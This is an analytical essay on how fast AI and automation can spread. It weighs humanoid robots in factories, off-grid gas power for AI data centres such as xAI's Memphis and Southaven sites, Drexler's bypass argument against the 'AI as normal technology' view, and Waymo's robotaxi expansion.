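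Suppliers tend to stress the changes that a human-shaped robot avoids. In *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing*, written for Siemens, Garg (2026) says that humanoids and digital twins (software models of a plant) can modernise existing factories without costly infrastructure upgrades or major disruption. Siemens sells digital twins, so it has an interest in this claim. A simulation could show in advance that a robot can't reach a shelf or will block a forklift, which would reduce the dip in productivity. It is less likely to help with the loss of shop-floor knowledge that McElheran and colleagues found in older plants.

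### Factories that build robots

Designers of a new plant, such as Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing, can avoid some of these difficulties. Phones suit production without people because a line makes huge numbers of small, nearly identical products. A new plant that makes large machines with flexible cables and many variants would be harder to run without people.

Robot makers have good reason to automate their own plants, since doing so demonstrates their product. *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a visit to a Munich factory where Agile Robots uses robots to assemble other robots, including a humanoid called Agile ONE. People still do the most difficult work, such as assembling the hands and putting together the finished robot. The company aimed to ship thousands of units in 2026 and said it had already installed more than 20,000 automation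 systems worldwide.

The work left to people limits how fast a plant like this can expand. If people still do a fifth of the labour that goes into each robot, the same workforce can make five times as many robots as it could by hand. To go beyond that, the company has to hire more people or also automate final assembly and the production of the robots' hands. Models in which robots reproduce themselves very quickly assume that people's share of the labour falls to nearly zero.

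In October 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that "early production" of the company's Optimus humanoid robot had begun in Fremont, California (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of a line that could make a million robots a year, and Musk expected to need "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate. The first customers would use the robots in industry and should receive them in 2027.

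A capacity of a million robots a year means one every 32 seconds if the line never stops. That capacity is weak evidence of how many robots Tesla was making in late 2026, and even weaker evidence of how many customers had useful work for them. Musk has often missed his timetables. Tesla is building the new line at its existing car factory in Fremont, where it already has roads, a power connection and experienced staff.

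The ramp-up is part of the construction lag, because a finished line earns little until it runs at speed. When Tesla introduced the Model 3, problems with automation held up production, and McElheran and colleagues cite this as a warning. New equipment can therefore go through a dip of its own, even with no old routines to disrupt. The owner of an existing plant can keep selling its usual products during a trial, as BMW does, while a company with only a new plant has nothing else to sell.

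Optimus adds another difficulty because Tesla is still revising the production design, and each change to the robot may require new tools on the line. Tesla may have to scrap some of the line if it builds before the design is settled, but waiting would slow its learning about how to make and use robots in large numbers. Agile Robots' chief executive, Zhaopeng Chen, argues for expanding more gradually because robots have to earn money in factories and warehouses to pay for their own growth. Peterka's model makes a similar assumption about industries in general.

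### Whether the human shape will last

Robot makers disagree about whether humanoids have a long future in factories or are mainly a way to use existing buildings. Garg sees old factories as the next frontier for automation. Dulianinov (2026), in *Humanoid robots won't be the future*, expects specialised machines to win out over humanoids in factories. Agile Robots, where executive Rory Sexton says that "the factory is the product", takes a position between the two, making a humanoid but selling it as one component of an automated factory.

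Much of the disagreement is about how often a task changes. To illustrate with invented prices, suppose a specialised machine costs $600,000 to design and install, and then handles each part for $1 less than a humanoid would. It pays for itself after 600,000 parts, which takes four years in a plant that handles 150,000 a year. If the product changes sooner, the humanoid is cheaper. In a new plant, where nobody has to clear an old workstation or work around a running line, the specialised machine might cost only $200,000 and pay for itself in 16 months. Humanoids should therefore lose some of their advantage as new plants replace old ones.

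Humanoids could stay competitive in new plants for two reasons. If companies make millions of nearly identical humanoids, the price could fall far below that of machines that engineers design one at a time. An owner can also move a general-purpose robot to another task or sell it, while a specialised machine may be worth little more than scrap when the product changes. In Salter's terms, less of the money spent on a humanoid is sunk. Agile Robots is considering leasing robots to companies for their busy seasons, which would be impossible with a machine bolted to one production line.

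Factories can also use robots that have only some human features. Volvo's humanoids already have wheels instead of legs, which is sensible on a flat factory floor. Good hands would be more valuable than legs even in a new building, because many products have cables, clips and small parts that conventional grippers handle badly. In Munich, people still do this kind of work. A robot designed for new factories might therefore have humanlike hands but few other human features.

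Trials of humanoid robots at Spartanburg, Leipzig and Ghent can't show whether humanoids would be chosen for factories designed without human workstations, because all three plants were built for human workers. Better evidence would be what companies buy for such factories. If they mostly buy arms, conveyors and wheeled machines, humanoids will have been a way to retrofit old plants, and their market will shrink as those plants close.

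## AI data centres that build their own power supply

AI companies themselves depend on an old network, the electricity grid. In northern Virginia, a new data centre can wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Thomas recounts in *Bypassing the Grid* that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought in gas generators on trailers, which let it switch on its first computers in Memphis about four months after work on the site began. Many developers now want to generate their own power too. By October 2026 they had announced more than 115 GW of gas plants at US data centres, over twice California's peak demand, but only 4.9 GW was operating, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026).

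### Waiting for a connection

One gigawatt can power roughly 750,000 American homes, according to Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026). Before a utility connects a data centre of that size, it has to study which parts of the grid need upgrades, such as new transmission lines or larger transformers. Developers increasingly have to post large deposits or commit to paying for power whether or not they use it. Even then, the utility may delay the connection. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) describes utilities that promise 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because they can't get transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers any sooner.

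Delays are also long outside Virginia. The utility AEP Ohio signed no new data centre agreements between March 2023 and July 2025, while it studied how to serve an expected 30 GW of extra demand. In Texas, large users had requested about 226 GW of connections by November 2025, up from 63 GW at the end of 2024. Many new projects there are planned to open between 2028 and 2030, or later. Some of the requests are probably speculative. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) notes that requests used to be cheap and that developers could make a quick profit from sites with a claim to power.

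Uptime Institute's *Regulations for behind-the-meter power are emerging* (2026) warns that power systems in many markets around the world can't meet data centre operators' demand within five years. But the US accounts for 165 of the 181 GW of gas plants that the research firm BloombergNEF has tracked at data centres worldwide, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026).

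Four months is exceptionally fast for a large data centre, but other developers also work to much shorter schedules than grid operators do. In September 2025, Microsoft agreed to rent computers from a company called Nebius at a site in Vineland, New Jersey. Most of that capacity depended on an on-site gas plant that was supposed to start in 2026.

### What a delay costs

Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of computing capacity, or $11.6 million per megawatt per year. An owner who delays opening a data centre by several years to get cheaper electricity can therefore lose far more in rent than they save on power.

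Let *R* be the yearly revenue per gigawatt, *m* the share left after all costs except the power plant, *W* the number of years of waiting that on-site power avoids, and *K* the cost of the plant. The plant pays for itself before the grid connection arrives if

*mRW* > *K*

Holbrook and colleagues put *K* at about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity. If *R* is $11.6 billion and *m* is 20%, the plant has to save at least 2.2 years to be worth building. It would easily meet that threshold in northern Virginia, but perhaps not where the grid could connect the site in two years. If *m* is 50%, the plant has to save only about ten months. The calculation leaves out the plant's value after the site connects to the grid, which would make the plant a better investment.

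Holbrook and colleagues are much more optimistic, estimating that an AI company can earn back the cost of a power plant in 20 days. They assume yearly revenue of $100 billion per gigawatt and margins above 90%. That revenue comes from selling the output of AI models, so it could fall quickly if competition lowered prices. A company that only rents out computers gets roughly a tenth as much revenue.

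### Generators, batteries and flexible connections

Equipment on the customer's side of the electricity meter is called "behind the meter". It can supply a data centre that has no grid connection, or reduce how much power a connected one takes from the grid. The table compares the main options, mostly using Thomas's examples.

| Option | How soon | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines on trailers | GE Vernova says it can install a 35 MW unit in 14 days | Less efficient than a large power plant |
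| Turbines based on jet engines | Order in December 2025, first deliveries due in 2027 | $1.25 billion for 1.21 GW |
| Gas piston engines | Order in January 2026, deliveries from September 2026 to August 2027 | About 2 MW each, so a large site needs hundreds |
| Fuel cells | Agreement in May 2026, first use planned for later that year | Possibly about $2.9 million per MW |
| Batteries | xAI had 324 MW within a year of starting work | About $430 million for xAI's purchases; they store power but don't generate it |
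| Site beside an existing power plant | After regulators approve the arrangement | The plant may have to return its output to the grid in an emergency |
| Flexible grid connection | Before the utility finishes its upgrades | The data centre must accept cuts when power is short |
| Large, efficient gas turbines | Early 2030s for some customers, plus one to two years to install | The longest wait, but the lowest fuel use |

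The jet-engine turbines in the table come from Boom Supersonic, which is developing passenger aircraft and had never sold a generator. They cost about $1 million per megawatt, a fifth of Holbrook and colleagues' figure for a complete plant. Spare generators, batteries, electrical equipment and construction presumably account for much of the difference.

Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it, and emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide than turbines. The price in the table assumes that a $2.65 billion order by the utility group American Electric Power was for the 900 MW of fuel cells planned at a site in Wyoming. The companies haven't confirmed that the order was for this site.

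Batteries are useful even at a site with plenty of generators, because AI training's power use can rise and fall faster than an engine can follow. Other industries use batteries too. S&P Global describes a 50 MW battery that supports a new electric arc furnace at the minimill company Nucor's Arizona mill, where the grid is short of capacity.

A data centre can also buy power from a plant next door. In May 2026, Texas regulators approved such an arrangement between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data centre in Freestone County. This avoids building a new plant, but it can leave less power for other users. When instructed, the data centre must therefore cut its use or switch to backup generators so that the plant can return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

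A turbine can be installed in two weeks, but Holbrook and colleagues write that the air permit needed to run it can take a year or more, even in the fastest states. A gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year usually needs a full federal review, with pollution modelling and public comment. A developer can avoid that review by accepting a legal limit on the plant's fuel or running hours, but such a limit is difficult for a data centre, which needs power almost all the time.

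### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus 1, began receiving mobile gas generators in June 2024, and its first group of AI chips was running by early September. xAI installed turbines before it had permits for them, arguing that they were temporary. The local county later permitted 15, but xAI had run 35, according to Owen (2026), in *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35*.

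Colossus 1 now uses the grid, with gas generators and batteries as backup. Holbrook and colleagues describe the generators as a temporary supply until the utility could connect the site. Owen, summarising a CNBC documentary, instead writes that xAI had planned to stay off the grid but connected because swings in the computers' demand damaged the turbines. Owen's account is second-hand, but other developers also give such swings as their reason for buying batteries.

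For Colossus 2, xAI put the computers in Memphis and the power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where an affiliate bought a former power station site in July 2025. Mississippi allowed "temporary" turbines to run for up to a year without an air permit. Federal rules have a similar exemption, but only for piston engines, and the Environmental Protection Agency confirmed in January 2026 that large turbines don't qualify. A month later, *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) included thermal images of unpermitted turbines running at the site.

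In March, Mississippi's permit board unanimously approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued over the temporary turbines in April. In June, the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that shutting off the power would threaten AI innovation and national security. In July, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) revealed that regulators had counted 59 turbines. The count soon rose to 69, and the site's capacity to about 1,775 MW, according to *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney).

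People living nearby told Gaffney about a constant drone like an aircraft taking off, which a $7 million sound wall did little to reduce. At the end of July, the company, by then part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI, agreed to remove all 69 temporary turbines (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). Musk still plans to open one more building in November and another in December (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*). Officials were still studying the effects of a proposed power plant for a Southaven data centre, according to Yepez (2026, *Air permit being discussed for Mississippi SpaceXAI*).

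xAI got around the grid queue and ran much of its equipment before regulators had decided whether it could. Other developers may find this harder to repeat now that regulators, residents and courts know what to look for.

### How much exists

Estimates of planned capacity vary widely, partly because each firm decides for itself which announcements to take seriously. Thomas's research firm, Cleanview, works from permits, company filings and satellite images.

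| Source of estimate | Date | Planned | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, worldwide gas | March 2026 | 114 GW | 2 GW |
| Cleanview, US | Mid-2026 | 90 GW | 2 GW |
| Global Energy Monitor, US gas | Mid-2026 | 189 GW | – |
| Cleanview, US gas | October 2026 | Over 115 GW | 4.9 GW |
| BloombergNEF, worldwide gas | November 2026 | 181 GW | – |

The March figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Cleanview's 90 GW was more than a quarter of all planned US data centre capacity, but 60% of it existed only as announcements or early plans. Fermi America's much-publicised Texas project had shown no noticeable construction for months because it couldn't raise the money without a tenant, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*.

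By October, about 4% of the planned gas capacity was operating and another 15.8 GW was under construction. In mid-2026, Cleanview expected only about 3 GW to be operating by the end of the year, so construction seems to have gone faster than it forecast. Some of the increase in capacity under construction may come from a change in definition. The mid-2026 count listed only 1.1 GW of power plants as under construction, although data centres with plans for 7.8 GW were already being built.

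Equipment orders are firmer evidence than announcements. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for behind-the-meter AI sites, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. But an order doesn't guarantee that a plant will be built, and developers of failed projects have begun to resell their turbines. Cleanview's forecast for the end of 2027 ranges from 5 GW if many projects run late to 13 GW if every project with a signed tenant is on time. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect well over half of new US data centres to rely on their own power from 2028. They sell forecasts to the industry, and this one depends on whether data centre construction keeps accelerating.

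### A bypass of the queue

Most developers don't seem to want to stay off the grid permanently. Meta's data centre in El Paso, for example, will run off-grid for its first five years. The local utility will then probably seek to connect the site's gas plant to its network. In Virginia, Vantage has run a data centre on eight turbines since September 2025 but plans to connect it to the grid eventually.

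Reliability is one reason for off-grid projects to connect to the grid eventually. Holbrook and colleagues have seen off-grid projects that expect to have power 99% or 99.9% of the time, rising to 99.9% or 99.99% once they connect. At 99.9%, a site loses power for almost nine hours a year, while at 99.99% it loses power for less than one. A company training a model can save its progress and resume after a power cut, but one serving customers would have to turn them away. Two very large projects, in Utah and West Virginia, nevertheless plan to have no utility connection.

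Under Salter's rule, the owner of a stopgap on-site plant may also keep running it after the grid connection arrives, because its cost is already sunk. Musfika Mishi of BloombergNEF warns of "fossil fuel lock-in". Grid tariff design could make this less likely. AEP Ohio now requires data centres to pay for at least 85% of their requested capacity for 12 years, so a customer that has signed up saves less by running its own generators.

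On-site power still depends on strained suppliers. Three manufacturers control about 80% of the market for the largest and most efficient gas turbines, and utilities want those turbines too. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the utility serving Meta's Louisiana data centre has raised its plans from three gas plants to ten. Bloom Energy, the main fuel cell supplier, makes about 1 GW a year, while a single project in New Mexico would need 2.45 GW. New Mexico blocked the gas pipeline for that project, and the project will probably miss its 2027 opening date.

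Developers have partly avoided the turbine shortage by buying smaller, less conventional generators. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with off-grid data centre orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier. Generator supply has therefore grown faster than many people expected, although electricity could still be the slowest part of an AI-driven economy to grow. These data centres don't use the grid's power lines but still need gas pipelines, much as container ports replaced older docks but still needed roads and railways.

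Whether data centres keep bypassing the grid will depend on how quickly utilities improve. *The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers* (Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary, 2026) argues that grid connections are cleaner and more affordable, and can be fast enough. A shorter wait would lower *W*, which would weaken the case for on-site plants even if their price stayed the same.

### How regulators have responded

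In October 2025, the US Energy Department told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to write rules for the "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory" connection of large electricity users, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* (2026). That December, FERC ordered PJM, which runs the grid in parts of 13 states from Illinois to Washington, D.C., to offer new services to data centres beside power plants. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that one service lets a site connect before grid upgrades are complete if it accepts interruptions, and another lets it reserve only as much grid power as it expects to need.

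In June 2026, FERC gave all six regional grid operators under its authority 60 days to justify their rules for large electricity users or change them. Its orders cover faster studies, on-site generation, flexible service and protection for other customers. According to White & Case, large users would have to guarantee a minimum contribution to the grid's costs.

PJM's attempt to ration its capacity shows how difficult the details are. Its independent market monitor wanted large users to wait until there was enough generation and transmission for them. PJM's board instead chose to make them bring their own new capacity or accept power cuts on request, according to RTO Insider. FERC rejected most of the board's plan in October, partly because it intruded on the states' authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

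State policies differ. Ohio created a 45-day approval process for behind-the-meter plants, with no public hearing. Texas passed a law in 2025 that lets its grid operator disconnect users of more than 75 MW in an emergency, and by August 2026 its governor had announced a pause in data centre approvals, according to Fortune (2026). In November, voters in several parts of the US rejected data centre projects.

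Many of these disputes are about who pays. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy admitted in October that ordinary customers might have to cover part of the roughly $20 billion cost of power infrastructure for Meta's data centre, even if Meta stays for its full 20-year agreement. Pakistan's remaining grid customers have a similar problem, but Entergy is still building the power plants for Meta, which might leave.

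In November, PJM also proposed to study new power plants and large users together in a single one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). That could shorten the planning stage considerably, but a data centre that passed the review might still have to wait for a transformer.

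## Whether AI can go round the obstacles: the bypass argument and its critics

Developers who build their own power plants avoid the wait for a grid connection, though they still need gas and permits. Drexler expects AI to make detours like this common across the economy. If he is right, forecasters who only count obstacles will underestimate the speed of change. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect AI's effects to take decades, because much of what slows a new technology lies outside the technology itself.

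### Drexler's bypasses

In *The Bypass Principle*, Drexler accepts that chatbots spread easily while more consequential uses of AI have developed slowly. But he thinks people give obstacles too much weight, because obstacles are concrete, while ways round them may not exist yet. He describes bypasses at three levels.

The smallest unit AI can take over is the task. An employer can use AI for parts of a programmer's job, such as testing and debugging, while people do the rest, without waiting for AI that can do the whole job.

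AI could also speed up the design process. Software developers usually spend a long time going back and forth with users to find out what a program should do. AI systems could hold those conversations with everyone at the same time, check the answers for conflicts and suggest designs as they go. Drexler expects the same approach to speed up the design of chips, spacecraft and manufacturing systems.

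At the highest level, a new organisation replaces an old one. This works best when the organisation has a simple interface with its suppliers and customers. Roots of Progress describes one such firm, a car-parts maker in western India that receives sheet steel, presses and welds it, and delivers brake shoes to carmakers. Where an interface is too rigid, Drexler suggests that one company could own both sides and automate them together.

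Drexler applies the bypass idea to regulation too. AI could help engineers design products that comply with the rules from the start, and fill in government forms. Companies could also move some work to countries with more convenient laws. Finding such bypasses takes time and imagination, but Drexler thinks AI can help with that.

The support for these claims varies a lot:

| Claim | Support in Drexler's essay |
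|---|---|
| AI can automate parts of a job | An argument and a current example, programming |
| AI can replace slow processes | A plausible mechanism, but no measured result |
| New AI-based firms will replace inflexible ones | An argument about simple interfaces; the outcome itself is an assertion |
| AI can reduce regulatory delays | Several possible methods, but nothing on how long approval takes |
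| AI can find the bypasses | Mainly Drexler's own experience of brainstorming with AI |

His best example of a completed bypass is protein design, which was a long-standing bottleneck in making tiny, precise devices until AI methods got past it. He also cites a study at the US national laboratory at Los Alamos, in which researchers judged their own productivity gains "good to excellent" after several days with an AI model.

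*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, by an admirer of his work, notes that Drexler says little about which effects will come first. This matters for his conclusion that change will be faster than many people expect, because a bypass can exist and still be slow, as the minimills' half-century of competition with integrated steelworks shows.

### What 90% automation is worth

Drexler writes that a production system that is 90% automated "could leverage human effort by an order of magnitude". The arithmetic is right under some conditions. Let *h* be the share of the original working hours that people still have to do, and *r* the extra hours they spend checking and correcting the AI's work, as a share of the same total. Output per hour of human work then rises by a factor of

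1 / (*h* + *r*)

With *h* at 0.1 and no checking, the factor is 10. If checking takes another 5% of the original hours, the factor falls to 6.7. The 90% also has to be a share of hours. If AI takes over nine of a job's ten tasks but the tenth takes 40% of the time, the factor is only 2.5.

The time needed to finish a single project follows a similar rule, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If people and AI work in turn, and the AI does its part *s* times as fast as people used to, the project speeds up by a factor of

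1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

If *h* is 0.1, AI that works 10 times as fast makes the project 5.3 times as fast, and AI that works 100 times as fast makes it 9.2 times as fast. No AI can make the project more than 10 times as fast unless it also takes over some of the remaining human work.

Drexler is right that a firm can gain enormously before the last 10% of the work, which still needs people, limits its output. With the same staff, the firm reaches that limit once output has grown tenfold, or sooner if the remaining work needs rare skills, comes in bursts, or can't be split among several people.

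Even a tenfold rise in output per worker may not close an old plant. In the earlier example, a new plant's full cost was $80 a unit and the old plant cost $60 a unit to run. Suppose wages make up $20 of the $80. Automating 90% of the labour saves $18, which lowers the new plant's cost to $62 before the owner pays for any robots. That is still more than $60, so under Salter's rule the old plant stays open. To close it, AI would also have to make the building, the machines or the materials cheaper.

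### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, compares AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI will have to pass through the same stages as other powerful technologies, and that each stage has its own speed limit.

They distinguish invention, the development of new AI methods, from innovation, the development of products that use them. Adoption and diffusion come later. In an example from the legal review site Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion requires law firms to take up the tool in large numbers. The table is based on Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

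| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Poor reliability and last-mile problems |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning and safety |
| Adaptation | Highly personalised software | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and social norms |

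A better model directly speeds up only the first stage. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that earlier technologies have already brought many of the easy improvements. The steps that still hold up a workflow tend to involve regulation or other outside constraints, so speeding up the rest may achieve little. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

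They describe their view as a prescription as well as a prediction, and write that many limits on AI's power are, "and should be", external to AI systems. Even if a safety rule is a good idea, governments may not adopt it and companies may not obey it.

Their position had changed somewhat by November 2026. In the 2025 guide, they wrote that researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. They also conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if this happened. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan regular tests for early signs of self-improvement. They still see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by AI agents.

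Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They agree that clinical trials, more than drug discovery, may limit how soon AI improves medicine, but they ask whether computer simulations could do some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. This is close to Drexler's idea of replacing a process. The remaining difference is largely who has to act, since a new company can replace its own design process but can't reform a drug regulator.

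### Ding on skills and diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it across many industries, even if another country invented it. In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), he gives the example of wrought iron. Britain developed a cheap way to make it in the late 1700s, but the main effect on growth came only after about 1815, once precision machining and iron machinery had spread.

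His second example is machine tools. Britain, France and Germany were stronger in science than the US between 1870 and 1914, but American manufacturers used machine tools in more industries. Ding gives much of the credit to a broad supply of ordinary engineers. A federal law helped create universities in every state, and their number grew from fewer than 20 to more than 100 within a few decades. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers. Germany trained many, but they concentrated on theory and had weak links with industry.

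Ding suggests that AI might take four decades to affect national productivity, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. If the count starts from the advances of the 2010s, the effect would come in the 2050s. However, a few countries' histories can't establish a fixed delay, and new technologies now reach most countries sooner than they used to.

Drexler's most direct challenge to Ding's argument could be that AI will supply the missing engineers, and he does list shortages of skilled labour among the obstacles it can bypass. But the German case suggests that expertise isn't enough if it has little connection to the factories that need it. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) makes a similar point about firms. It argues that because the best models are now available to almost everyone, differences in results must come from how well each firm can absorb them. Some firms also have work better suited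 to AI, so absorption may not explain the whole difference, but equal access to a model clearly doesn't give firms equal results.

### Whether AI workers need integrating

A sufficiently capable AI system might help its buyer reorganise the factory, which a steam engine or an electric motor couldn't do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises the argument that such systems could adapt to each organisation, solve problems with their own deployment and learn on the job. If so, the slow spread of earlier technologies would be weaker evidence of how fast AI will spread.

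Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that an able worker still needs things that other people control. *As AI gets faster, the enterprise bottleneck moves* (Miller, 2026) lists data, identity, workflows and testing as places where delays appear as models improve. An AI agent might learn a purchasing job in an afternoon, but someone still has to give it access to the accounts and decide how much it may spend. In 2025, OpenAI was sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models, so integration evidently still took human effort.

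Companies already have routines for giving new employees accounts, instructions and supervisors. An AI worker that could use the same routines would need fewer new complements, much as Volvo's humanoid robots can use workstations designed for people. But the routines may not work for the volume of work involved, because a manager who can review 20 purchase orders a day can't review 2,000.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples also supports the bypass argument. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this in their guide as evidence that people can have access to a technology without using it. But they also report that use rose dramatically with GPT-5, which chose the model automatically and so removed a step that users were failing to take. That kind of fix is easy in a chatbot but much harder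 in a hospital or a steelworks, where one supplier can't change everyone's working methods overnight.

### Whether newcomers can avoid regulation and liability

AI can shorten the company's part of an approval process. Suppose a factory's permit application takes six months to prepare and a year to review. If AI prepared it instantly, the total would fall from 18 months to 12. Fewer errors in the application might also shorten the review, but most of the remaining delay would stay unless the regulator changed its own process.

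Drexler suggests moving to other countries only for work with "weak geographical constraints". A company can design a machine almost anywhere, but a taxi has to drive in the city where its passengers are. xAI tried a local version of this bypass with its turbines in Mississippi, which supplied power quickly but also led to a lawsuit. Regulators can sometimes have authority over a bypass but act too slowly to stop it.

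Drexler also notes that most AI development and use had fallen outside existing regulation when he wrote. New activities often do, but once they compete with an established trade, they tend to face that trade's rules. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on AI legal advice, which would affect a new company as much as an old law firm.

Liability can even be a larger problem for a newcomer than for an established company. A taxi driver who causes a crash may share the blame with the taxi company, but if the car has no driver, the company that runs it is the obvious one to sue. A small company that can't pay for insurance and lawyers may need an established partner.

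### Whether competition removes slow firms

Drexler writes that, with enough AI, more agile competitors will replace inflexible manufacturers. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* objects that people too readily dismiss court cases, compliance and old computer systems with a vague remark about "competitive pressures". Such pressures work only where a rival can enter the market and customers can switch to it. Air traffic control, for example, doesn't meet these conditions, because nobody can set up a competing service over the same airport.

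Competition can also spread AI without replacing anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor point to legal services and scientific research, where productivity gains can feed an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write more arguments, the lawyers are more productive but the clients may be no better off.

Where newcomers can compete, the pace depends on how much faster they grow than the incumbents. Newcomers that start with 1% of the market and follow a Fisher-Pry curve reach half of it in six to seven years if the ratio of their share to the incumbents' doubles every year, and in just over 11 years if the ratio grows by 50% a year. For minimills in hot-rolled bars, the ratio grew by only about 11% a year. At that rate, newcomers would take about 44 years. Competition could therefore remove slow firms much faster than it did in steel, but only if AI gives newcomers a larger advantage or lets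 them expand more easily.

In November 2026, economists told Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve that firms, not technology, set the pace of AI adoption, according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). They described current use as "wide but shallow". This fits the view that established firms are adopting AI slowly, but it is little evidence of how fast new firms could replace them.

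### Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis on ordinary roads. It replaces the driver but still uses the most expensive part of the old system, the road network. In most of its cities it also competes with ride-hailing companies, though in Austin and Atlanta it gets its passengers through Uber. It doesn't need taxi companies to convert their cars or retrain anyone.

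By 1 September 2026, Waymo operated in 13 metropolitan areas. It doesn't publish its fleet sizes, but Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* ("4 million trips a month?"), reproduces estimates from Bloomberg. These are the five areas at the top of the list:

| Area | Cars | Service area (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 860 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 310 |
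| Phoenix | over 500 | over 900 |
| Austin | over 300 | over 390 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 260 |

Both sides can find support in Waymo's history. Google began developing driverless cars in 2009, and Waymo opened its first driverless service to the general public, near Phoenix, in 2020. Narayanan cites self-driving cars as an example of adoption limiting innovation, because developers have to put cars on the road to find out what goes wrong. Semafor attributes the slow rollout to Google's awareness of the safety risk. In May 2025, for instance, Waymo recalled more than 1,200 vehicles after repeated collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers.

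Expansion has been much faster since the service began to work well. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes additions in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area within a single week in October. The new territory, about 650 km², equaled roughly a sixth of the area in Bloomberg's list. However, a larger service area can lead to more rides only once there are enough cars to cover it.

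Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. Waymo had at least 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so each car averaged at most about 24 rides a day. Nearly half of the miles were empty, so the cars drove almost two miles for every mile with a passenger. That reduces the saving from not paying a driver, although human drivers also cover some distance without passengers.

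These numbers don't include rides with human drivers, so they don't measure Waymo's share of the market. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) describes data from the company Gridwise showing that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived, which suggests that it has taken some of the market. Weaker demand or more drivers could also lower their earnings, so the timing alone doesn't prove that Waymo was responsible.

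A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how the work still left to people can limit an automated system. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* recounts that traffic lights failed across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dark junctions as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on.

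As an invented example, suppose 1,000 cars each request help once an hour, and each request takes a person one minute. If the requests are evenly spaced, 17 people can handle them. If a power cut makes every car request help once every five minutes, the company needs 200. People do very little of the work on an ordinary day, but the company has to either employ enough of them for a power cut or develop cars that can handle one without their help.

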